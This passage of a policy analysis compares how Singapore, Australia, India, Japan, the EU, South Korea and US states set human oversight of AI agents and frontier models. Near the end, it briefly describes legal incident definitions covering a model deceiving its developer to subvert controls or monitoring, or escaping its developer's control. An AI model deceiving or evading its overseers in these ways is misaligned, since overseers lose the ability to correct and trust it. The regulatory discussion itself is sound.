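IMDA admits that existing software handles some of this badly. Most authorisation systems fix permissions in advance, but the permissions an agent needs may change from moment to moment. Most authentication systems are designed for a single individual and work poorly when an agent serves several people with different rights or creates other agents to help it. Some risk will remain whatever the company does, and IMDA lets the company decide whether that risk is tolerable.

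### Where the agent has to stop and ask

To describe the human role, IMDA cites the levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed, but reduces them from five to four. In the accounts office, the four levels would work as follows.

| IMDA's level | The payment assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | The clerk directs and approves every step. |
| Agent and human collaborate | The assistant asks before significant steps, such as making a payment, and the clerk can take over at any time. |
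| Agent operates, human approves | The assistant asks only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. |
| Agent operates, human observes | The assistant asks for nothing, and somebody may audit its payments afterwards. |

IMDA does not attach these levels to particular amounts of risk. It gives more definite advice about individual actions, and lists several kinds that should wait for a person's approval. These include high-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law, and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, making a payment or sending a message. The agent should also stop when it does something unusual, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may set their own limits too, such as a sum above which they want to confirm a purchase.

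This is more specific than China's "high-risk operations", but if every message counts as irreversible, a customer-service agent would need a person's approval for every reply, and a company would have little use for it. IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of all agents' work becomes impractical at scale. So the company again has to decide which irreversible actions matter enough to need approval.

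The ministry in charge, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), has since stated the rule more firmly. In a written answer to parliament on 6 May, it said that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions happen without human review (MDDI, 2026). Read literally, this covers any irreversible action, however little is at stake, so even a routine email would need review because it can't be unsent. A company could perhaps satisfy the ministry by having someone review the template and recipient list in advance, though neither text settles whether that is enough.

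Nobody can list unusual behaviour in advance, so software has to detect something like a long delivery route before a person can judge it. IMDA therefore recommends automated monitoring alongside human approval, with alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or repeated failures to use a tool. It also suggests using statistical methods to spot odd sequences of actions, and using agents to monitor other agents.

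### Reviewers who approve by habit

IMDA links agents' capability to human supervision most clearly when it discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has performed well. IMDA expects this bias to become a bigger problem as agents improve. A clerk who has read 1,000 correct payment requests from an agent has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, and she gets less practice at finding errors as the agent makes fewer of them.

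IMDA proposes that requests for approval be short and give context, without long logs or raw data. For a complicated plan, it suggests that the reviewer could edit the plan before the agent begins, which makes it more likely that the reviewer reads it. Companies should train reviewers to recognise common failures, such as inconsistent reasoning or reliance on an outdated policy, and regularly audit whether human oversight still works.

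On these audits, the May update suggests more concretely that companies monitor how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond, according to Baker McKenzie. Response times help with the case of the clerk who has rejected none of 4,000 payments, because a minute on each suggests that she read them and two seconds suggests that she didn't. But a slow reviewer may only have been away from her desk, so response times can justify a closer look at her work but can't prove that she did it well.

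The update also warns that if agents take over entry-level tasks, employees may over time lose the basic knowledge they need to do critical work by hand when an agent fails. Companies also need people who have done the work themselves to oversee agents competently.

### Three Singapore cases

One of the case studies that IMDA included in the update links risk to human control in a way that the framework itself does not. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) describes an agent that Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, built to handle internal IT support requests. Dayos assesses each type of request for the severity of its impact, its reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight, which are largely the same factors as in PDPC's second edition.

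The agent resets passwords without asking, because the harm is small and anyone can reverse it, and staff audit those actions every two weeks. For requests of moderate severity whose effects people can only partly reverse, it diagnoses the problem, proposes a repair and waits for approval. It may not change anyone's permissions at all. At the highest level of risk, a person therefore does the work instead of supervising the agent more closely.

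Tencent, the Chinese technology company, supplied the example of CodeBuddy, an agent that writes, tests and deploys software for its engineers. By default, the agent asks for permission before it edits files, runs commands, makes network requests or uses external tools. Engineers can change some of these settings to reduce the number of requests, but this also lets them loosen the controls. Tencent partly compensates with continuous automated monitoring, which makes the agent ask again if a command looks suspicious, even if the engineer approved it in advance. The agent also explains complicated commands in plain English so that engineers know what they are approving.

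The third case also uses a gradual rollout as a means of control. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without external tools. During this phase it prepared for a wider rollout by building central logging and monitoring, testing its guardrails against attacks, and finding ways to reduce the mental load on the people approving the agents' actions. It therefore had to guess less about the monitoring it needed than if it had fixed the level on the first day.

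The companies and the agency are describing their own systems, so these cases are examples of workable designs but weak evidence that the designs prevent harm. Dayos grades types of request, Tencent grades commands, and GovTech grades the users and systems that an agent may reach, and all three approaches fit IMDA's framework.

Singapore gives companies tools to check themselves. PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* is a self-assessment guide, with a chapter of questions and industry examples on the level of human involvement. Singapore also developed AI Verify, a testing toolkit that *Governing Intelligence*, a scholarly article on the country's approach, calls the world's first for AI governance. A company can use both without showing a regulator the result. When member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk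 sectors, MDDI did not name a trigger. The ministry said it would work with sector regulators to monitor how agents are used and adjust the framework as necessary.

### Australia: autonomy and stakes

Australia states its rule most directly of the four countries. Under "Maintain human control", the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) recommends that organisations match human oversight to the system's autonomy and the stakes. Automated monitoring may be enough for a low-stakes use, while a high-stakes decision may need mandatory human review. The organisation itself would impose that requirement on its staff, since the guidance is voluntary and the government has dropped a plan for compulsory guardrails.

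Most systems fall between these points, and a system can be high on one variable and low on the other. A program that reorders stationery may be entirely autonomous with almost nothing at stake. A model that advises a bank on home loans may decide nothing by itself, even though a family's house depends on its advice. The centre gives no rule for combining the two variables, but its examples suggest that stakes should count for more, because it ties mandatory review to high stakes without mentioning autonomy.

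Whatever the level, the organisation should build in ways for people to pause the system, override it, reverse its actions or shut it down. It should train overseers in the system's limits and tell them when to intervene. It should also keep another way of performing critical functions. Having this backup makes the other recommendations more credible, because a manager will hesitate to switch off a system if doing so stops her business.

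The National Artificial Intelligence Centre wrote this short version for organisations that are new to AI. Its longer version, for specialists, has a section called "AI system attributes and their levels of risk". The section describes six attributes and lists twelve yes-or-no questions about them. Each "yes" points to a higher risk, but the section doesn't assign risk levels.

| Attribute | What the questions ask |
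|---|---|
| Technical architecture | Is the system opaque? Does it use generative AI in ways that could produce harmful output? |
| Purpose | Does it affect a person legally or significantly? Would the harm be hard to contest or put right? |
| Context | Does it affect people with extra legal protection, such as children? Will it operate in a public space? |
| Data | Does it use confidential or personal data? Are the data unrepresentative? Could they lead to unwanted bias? |
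| Autonomy | Does it operate autonomously? Does it decide without meaningful human oversight? |
| System design | Does it serve many purposes, or could people easily adapt it beyond its intended use? |

The questions help a company notice sources of risk, but somebody still has to judge how much each source matters in the case at hand. Counting the yes answers would be a mistake. A frontier model that drafts contracts for a lawyer might get four, because it is opaque, generates text that could do harm, handles confidential material and can do many other things. A simple program that matches invoices and pays them would get three, because it handles confidential data, acts autonomously and pays without a person's review. Yet the lawyer reads every draft, while nobody checks the program's payments before they go out.

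Under autonomy, the centre adds that risk grows with the time between a failure and someone recognising the harm. Two equally autonomous systems may therefore need different monitoring. People nearby will hear an autonomous forklift drop a pallet, but an employer whose recruitment model rejects good applicants may never meet them, and has to search its records to find the mistake.

The questions on autonomy also make the assessment circular. An organisation uses a system's risk to choose the level of oversight, but one of the questions is whether the system already has oversight. In the centre's own example, a chatbot that answers simple questions while an employee can monitor it is low-risk, and the risk grows if it runs day and night without oversight and takes on harder questions. A careless company might rate a chatbot low-risk because an employee watches it, conclude that automated monitoring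 is enough for a low-risk system, and reassign the employee. To avoid this, a company can assess the system first as though nobody were watching, and then again with the safeguards in place. The guidance does include reassessing risks after controls are in place.

Under the longer version of Australia's guidance, developers of general-purpose AI should conduct safety evaluations "that scale with model capabilities". Examples include tests for offensive cyber capabilities, for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for ways around a model's safeguards. Developers should also provide for human intervention when new capabilities emerge, by pausing the system, restricting its tools or bringing in independent overseers. Australia thus asks developers to scale testing by capability and every organisation to scale oversight by autonomy and stakes. This division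 is sensible because developers can examine a model before they know who the customers are, and customers know what depends on the model's answers.

The guidance replaced a voluntary standard from September 2024 that focused on deployers, and it now marks which practices are especially relevant to developers. It recommends that each organisation record who is accountable for human oversight across the supply chain. It also recommends that developers tell downstream organisations about changes to a model, which would help the accounts office whose assistant is switched to a stronger model overnight.

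The centre recommends keeping a register of AI systems with their test results and review dates. It also recommends an independent review of testing for general-purpose systems and for uses that need enhanced practices, though the reviewer may come from inside the organisation. Each organisation decides whether a system needs regular audits. The centre cites a 2025 survey that suggests good intentions may not be enough, in which 78 percent of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance but only 29 percent had put the relevant practices in place.

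### India: risk and graded liability

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines include human oversight in the principle of putting people first and as a safeguard against loss of control. But they do not define levels of oversight, from light monitoring to approval of every decision. The ministry instead ties its expectations to harm, using a system's setting as a guide to it. It recommends a risk assessment framework specific to India, based on evidence of actual harm, and expects more of companies whose systems have sensitive uses or affect vulnerable groups.

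For most risks the guidelines rely on voluntary measures, such as industry codes and technical standards, and on existing law. They also recommend graded liability, under which a company's responsibility for harm would depend on its function, the level of risk and whether it took due care. Because this grades only the consequences of a failure, the company has to work out for itself how much monitoring due care requires.

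Suppose a payment assistant sends a customer's refund to a stranger. The firm that built the assistant might bear more responsibility if it sold the product without an approval step, while the company using it might bear more if it switched that step off. Either would be better placed if it had records showing that someone had monitored the payments. Graded liability could therefore encourage closer monitoring of riskier systems, but only if courts and regulators apply it, because the guidelines create no new liability.

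They address everyone in the chain from developers to deployers, as well as the government bodies meant to coordinate policy. For checking, they rely on measures such as transparency reports, complaint channels and a national database of AI incidents. Officials can use an incident database to see where human oversight has failed across many companies, but it would give a single company little information about whether its own clerk is reading the requests she approves.

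### Japan: safeguards in proportion to risk

Japan's economy and communications ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and have revised them since. The guidelines address developers, providers that build AI into products and services, and companies that use AI in their business. All three should follow a risk-based approach, putting effort into safeguards in proportion to the size and probability of the harm.

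Japan's approach resembles Singapore's matrix, but the Japanese ministries apply it to every kind of safeguard and do not tie it to fixed degrees of human involvement. A company might respond to a higher risk with human approval, better data, a narrower use or a mixture of these. The guidelines warn against relying too much on automated output, so a person should keep exercising judgement where a decision calls for it. They also favour repeated assessment and adjustment over a single decision at launch. Checklists and worksheets help companies assess themselves.

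Capability matters mainly for a separate class of advanced AI systems. For these, the guidelines draw on the Hiroshima Process, the G7's principles and code of conduct for organisations that develop such systems. The code calls for testing and risk management throughout a system's life. Developers of models in this class have more recommended duties, but a clinic or shop that uses the same model still sets its human oversight by the risk of its own use.

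Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 leaves the ministries' earlier guidelines for business voluntary. It sets up a framework for national AI policy and asks businesses to cooperate with that policy, but it has no penalties for those that do not. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice based on its findings. The act also calls for government guidelines in line with international norms.

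### The four countries side by side

Only Singapore's guidelines name degrees of human involvement, but its guidelines for agents leave companies to decide which degree suits which risk. In every row below, the level of monitoring depends on harm, permissions or autonomy before capability.

| Guideline | What raises the level | Steps on the scale | Whom it addresses | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
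| Singapore, model framework (2019, revised 2020) | Probability and severity of harm; since 2020 also its reversibility, with feasibility as a further consideration | Human out of, over or in the loop | Organisations that use AI | Self-assessment guide |
| Singapore, framework for agents (2026) | The agent's permissions and autonomy, the task, and whether people can reverse its actions | Four levels, from observing to operating, plus approval for particular actions | Organisations that deploy agents | Internal audits of reviewers, automated monitoring |
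| Australia (2025) | Autonomy and stakes; capability for developers' testing | Two examples, automated monitoring and mandatory human review | Developers and deployers | Register, independent review, and audits where the organisation sees a need |
| India (2025) | Risk of harm, especially in sensitive uses | None for monitoring; a proposal to grade liability | The whole chain of developers and deployers, and government bodies | Transparency reports, complaints, incident database |
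| Japan (2024, revised since) | Size and probability of harm; extra duties for developers of advanced systems | No fixed steps | Developers, providers and business users | Checklists and worksheets for self-assessment |

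## How do binding laws set the degree of oversight?

Binding laws assign duties much as Australia's voluntary guidance does. Laws that apply to particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, require somebody to monitor the system. Laws that apply according to a model's capability, which lawmakers estimate from the computation used to train it, mostly require the developer to assess the dangers and follow a safety plan. These laws rarely specify the degree of human involvement, so a company with a legal duty of oversight usually still has to choose between approving each decision, watching the system live and reading the records later.

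The European Union and South Korea regulate AI by both its use and its capability. California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with laws on frontier developers, regulate it by capability and company size.

| Law | What brings a system or model under it | Must people monitor it in use? | Must the developer follow a safety plan of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No, the Act sets the requirements |
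| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training above 10^25 operations creates a presumption | No | Yes, if it signed the Code of Practice |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | A listed field and a possible serious effect on people | Yes | Yes, a risk management plan |
| South Korea, high-performance AI | Training of at least 10^26 operations, plus two further conditions | A team must watch for incidents | Yes, a risk management programme |
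| California, New York, Illinois | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | No | Yes, and it must publish the plan |

### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers or a safety component of one, or if its maker intends it for certain uses in eight areas. A bulletin on Mondaq (2026) lists these areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the justice system.

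The payment assistant in the accounts office appears to fit none of these areas, so it could pay any sum to anyone without coming under the Act's rules on human oversight. A tool that ranks job applicants does come under those rules, even if it only advises a recruiter. The rules protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a company that loses its own money by paying a bad invoice needs another remedy.

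Under the July 2026 wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures for high-risk systems must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Australia's rule, based on autonomy and stakes, is very similar. Article 14 does not list capability as a factor, although a more capable system may bring greater risks.

The system's provider can build safeguards into it, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The provider of the hiring tool might add a screen that explains each low ranking, and instruct employers to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

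- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The list names abilities but does not specify how often anyone has to use them. A recruiter who approves every rejection before it goes out has all five, and a colleague who reviews the rankings on Fridays and can reverse any of them may have them too. Either arrangement could satisfy Article 14 if it were proportionate, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

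Article 14 sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. The strictest rule on human involvement may therefore not apply where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

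An inspector also needs a way to tell whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, discusses methods that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on how well people oversee a system. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the hiring tool has a stop button and that the recruiter attended a course. In an experiment, the inspector could place strong applicants at the bottom of the ranking and count how many the recruiter still selects. The experiment would reveal more, but running one for every system would take time and money.

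Technical standards may eventually narrow the range of acceptable designs. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that companies could follow to be presumed compliant with the law. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, reported that three standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were open for comment in May 2026. Most of the others were still in preparation.

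### The employer's own duties

The Act also gives duties to the deployer, in this case the employer that uses the hiring tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Authority is the easiest of these to neglect. A junior recruiter who can override the tool may soon stop doing so if she has to justify every override to an impatient manager.

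The employer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool's operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, the employer must also inform workers and their representatives. It must tell applicants that the system is used in decisions about them. An applicant who knows this can at least question a result that the recruiter overlooked.

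If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Australia's guidance recommends that an organisation be able to switch a system off, whereas Article 26 specifies circumstances in which it must do so.

The employer can organise its own staff as it likes when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so in practice a bank's standard may come from its financial regulator.

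These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act on 8 July 2026, after a political agreement in May to postpone the high-risk rules. The start date for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For the regulated products in Annex I, it is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until December 2027, Article 14, like IMDA's framework in Singapore, gives employers no enforceable duty to monitor their hiring tools. Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

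### A human reviewer does not change the class

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a person take the final decision. As Data Protection Report quotes them, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so a tool for ranking applicants keeps its classification even if a person reviews the ranking.

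EU law first sets a system's risk class, then makes human oversight one of the conditions for lawfully using a system in that class. This avoids the circularity in Australia's questions on autonomy, where the risk rating depends partly on the oversight already in place.

Article 6(3) does let some systems in the listed areas out of the class. A system can qualify if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
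- improves work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment, unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that a person will make.

The Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. A provider may cite a human reviewer's role as evidence that its system performs only a preparatory task, but adding a reviewer to the instructions is not enough. A system that profiles people is high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

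The draft's employment examples show that small differences in what a system does can decide whether the high-risk rules apply. Software that writes a job advertisement from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications can qualify as procedural, but not if it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job. A program that extracts information from CVs can stay outside the high-risk class, but one that ranks the applicants cannot. The high-risk rules also cover a system that assigns work according to a person's reliability, but not one that assigns shifts by location and availability.

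The draft also covers agents used together. An employer might use one agent to read CVs, another to score them and a third to write the rejections. Mondaq reports that the Commission would assess the three as a single system, even though each is fairly harmless by itself. ExxonMobil's reviewers similarly graded an assembled data system higher than its parts.

Capability affects oversight here in one indirect way. A second bulletin on Mondaq (2026) explains that, under the draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its functions and capabilities make high-risk uses reasonably foreseeable and its provider has not clearly and consistently excluded them. The more a system can do, the more such uses its provider has to foresee. An employer that turns a general-purpose tool into an agent for sifting CVs can itself become the provider, and then has to design the oversight as well as staff it.

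The guidelines are not binding, even in their final form, though the lawyers on Mondaq expect authorities to treat them as a benchmark.

### Powerful models in the European Union

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products, depend on capability. Under Article 51, such a model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 12 days at full speed to reach that number.

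The number is a presumption, so a developer can contest it. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not in fact carry systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, after considering such things as its test results and number of users. Compute thus serves as a first filter, and other evidence can correct it. (How closely compute follows capability is a question for the section on measurement.)

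A developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties under Article 55:

- It evaluates the model, including with tests in which people try to make it misbehave.
- It assesses and reduces systemic risks.
- It records serious incidents and reports them to the Commission's AI Office.
- It protects the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack.

None of these duties requires a person in or on the loop when a customer uses the model. But both sets of rules apply if a software firm builds the hiring tool on a frontier model. The model's developer must then test the model for systemic risk, the software firm must design the tool so that a person can oversee it, and the employer must find someone to do so.

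Developers can show that they comply by using the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory to that chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework that defines risk levels, the safeguards it will apply at each, and when it would consider a risk acceptable. The signatory also gathers evidence about the model's risks after release. This is a form of monitoring, but it covers the model's uses as a whole, and nobody has to watch what the model does in a particular office.

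The words "oversight" and "monitoring" can mislead because the EU's GPAI Code of Practice uses them to describe how people inside a company manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains Commitment 8 of the Code, under which a developer assigns four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A board committee might handle risk oversight and an internal auditor risk assurance, and neither would need to see a model's output. The Code also requires the developer to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, while Singapore's guidance on agents leaves this to the company.

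Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must show in another way that it meets them.

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

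### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's duties on human oversight. In *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen explains the Act together with a presidential decree and the guidelines of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which supply most of the detail. The guidelines interpret the law but are not binding.

High-impact AI is the Korean counterpart to the EU's high-risk class. It covers systems in listed fields, such as energy, healthcare, transport, employment and loans, that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. But the ministry takes the opposite view to the Commission on human reviewers. A system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority really examines the output and makes the final decision, but it probably is if the review is only a formality.

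If an online lender scores loan applicants with AI, the EU classes the scoring system as high-risk whether or not a loan officer makes the decision. In South Korea, the lender can usually keep the system out of the high-impact class by giving the officer real authority over the decision. This is a useful incentive because the lender benefits only if the human review is careful rather than nominal.

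The two are hard to tell apart. The lender makes and documents the assessment itself before the system goes into use, when the officer has not yet reviewed any files. She may read every file in the first month but skim them by the sixth. By the ministry's reasoning, the system would then be moving towards the high-impact class, but no new software or change of purpose would alert anybody. The EU's rule is blunter but does not depend on predicting how she will behave.

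Human review is only one factor in how a system is classified. For decisions about individuals, the ministry also considers whether the decision greatly changes a person's rights and whether they could recover from the harm. For medical devices, the country's law on digital medical products determines the class, regardless of human review.

The operator of a high-impact system must have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Eichen writes that the ministry divides this work between the developer and the company that offers the service. The developer designs criteria for when people should step in and builds error detection, diagnostic tools and an emergency stop. The company applies those criteria, makes sure its staff can override the system, and keeps the ability to pause or disable it. Both draw up an inspection plan,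 name the people responsible and set how often inspections happen.

An inspection schedule is more concrete than anything in Article 14, even though the company chooses the interval. The Korean rules also require a company to arrange human oversight and keep the records itself, though it can adopt the developer's measures for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users.

South Korea's act applies its rules for powerful models to what it calls high-performance AI. The duties begin only if a model passes 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold), represents the state of the art, and has the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. In the EU, once a model passes the threshold, the developer has the burden of arguing that the duties should not apply.

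Those duties come closer to live monitoring than the other rules based on compute. The developer must continuously watch for safety incidents and early signs of them, and appoint a response team independent of the company's business interests. Risk assessors must be separate from the development, business and marketing teams. The developer must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven days, and report on the resolution within 15 days. A team could meet the monitoring duty mainly with automated alerts, without reading every conversation. A system can be both high-performance and high-impact, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, and both sets of duties then apply.

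The penalties are light. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a company that breaks the high-impact rules faces a fine only if it ignores a formal order to correct the problem, and the maximum is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars).

Even that fine is largely on hold. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports a grace period of at least one year in 2026, during which the ministry will generally defer fines and investigations except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the period "multi-year" and quotes ministry documents that compare its effect to a regulatory moratorium. Eichen is less dismissive because the ministry can still issue corrective orders. The Korean duties are legally binding, but for now a company that neglects them is unlikely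 to be investigated or fined unless serious harm occurs.

### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws on frontier models apply to developers, so a hospital or bank that uses such a model has no duty of oversight under them. All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. A model that took 5 × 10^25 operations would come under the EU's presumption but not under any of the state laws. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

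| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Start of duties | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for a disclosure statement; 1 January 2028 for the safety plan and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
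| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The main duty is nearly identical in the three texts. Under AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan covers the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow from them, and the use of outside assessors. It also covers the developer's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model.

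The legislatures let each developer set its own thresholds and safeguards. Suppose one company promises that staff will watch every internal session in which an agent can change security settings, while a competitor promises a weekly automated scan of the logs. Each could comply by publishing its plan and following it. If the first company dismissed half its reviewers without changing its plan and some sessions went unwatched, it would break the law, even if it still watched more closely than its competitor. It could lawfully lower its standard by changing the plan and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days.

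The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a lack of human oversight, but none of the three laws sets a minimum amount of oversight. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

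New York's law originally set tougher penalties. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, until the amendment of March 2026 cut these limits to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives supervision to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can make further rules on reporting and publication. Large developers must file a statement with it disclosing who they are and who owns them, or pay $1,000 for each day they don't.

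Illinois went further by requiring audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor, who has access to unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

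Such an auditor could discover that the promised reviewers do not exist, which an outsider could not learn from the published plan. But she audits compliance with the act, which lets the developer choose its safeguards. If she found the weekly log scan running as described, she would have little basis for failing the company, even if she thought the scan was inadequate. Third-party verifiers under China's framework face the same limit when a company has written its own grading scale.

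Employees are another check on whether a developer follows its plan. California and Illinois protect staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and require large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's act has no such protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties in each state, though employees in California can sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini.

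The duty to report incidents gives developers some reason to monitor their models but does not directly require it. One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert "controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. In California, the developer has 15 days to report such an incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it has learned enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Neither deadline may ever start if nobody at the company looks closely at what the model is doing.

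## What does a binding law add, and what does it cost?

A binding law gives outsiders the power to inspect a company and punish it, and sometimes gives the people affected a right they can use. The company usually has about as much freedom under a law as under a guideline to decide how closely a person watches the system. A law is slower to revise and requires more paperwork, though both vary a good deal from one law to another.

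### An agent that decides small loans

Suppose an online lender uses an AI agent for consumer loans of up to 2,000 euros. The agent reads each application, looks up the applicant's credit record, decides, and transfers the money if it approves the loan. It handles 400 applications a day and refuses 150 of them. In the table, "text" marks what the document specifies, and "company" marks what the lender or the agent's maker decides.

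| Scheme | Who watches? | At what point? | Who checks? | What happens on failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Framework 3.0 | Text: a person approves high-risk operations. Company: which person. | Text: before the operation. Company: whether an ordinary loan is high-risk. | The company, a third party and regulators' spot checks, according to a body that helped draft it. | Text: no penalty. Other laws may apply. |
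| Singapore, agent framework | Text: a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions. Company: which person. | Text: before the action, with payments as an example. Company: the sum above which this applies. | Text: the company audits its reviewers. Company: how often. | Text: a way to take the agent offline, no penalty. |
| Australia, guidance | Company: a person or automated monitoring, depending on the stakes. | Company. | Text: a register with test results. Company: whether the agent needs regular audits. | Text: people can pause, override or shut down the agent. No penalty. |
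| EU act, from December 2027 | Text: competent, trained people with authority. Company: how many. | Company: before each loan, live or afterwards, if proportionate. | Text: public authorities, with at least six months of logs to read. | Text: the lender suspends use and reports a risk. Fines reach €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. |
| California SB 53 | No duty, because the lender trains no frontier model. | No duty. | No duty. | No duty. |

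IMDA's guideline is more exact than the EU's act about when humans should be involved. Under the act, a lender could have someone read a sample of decisions every Friday, if that were proportionate to the risk.

But a rule that requires human review of irreversible actions may leave wrongful refusals unreviewed. A person reviews each of the 250 loans the agent grants because it involves a payment, but nobody has to review the 150 refusals, which involve none. If the agent has learned to distrust people who moved house recently, its mistakes will be among the refusals. The lender will eventually find its bad loans because it loses money on them, whereas a wrongly refused applicant just goes elsewhere. The EU's act protects the applicant's rights, so the overseer has reason to examine both loans and refusals.

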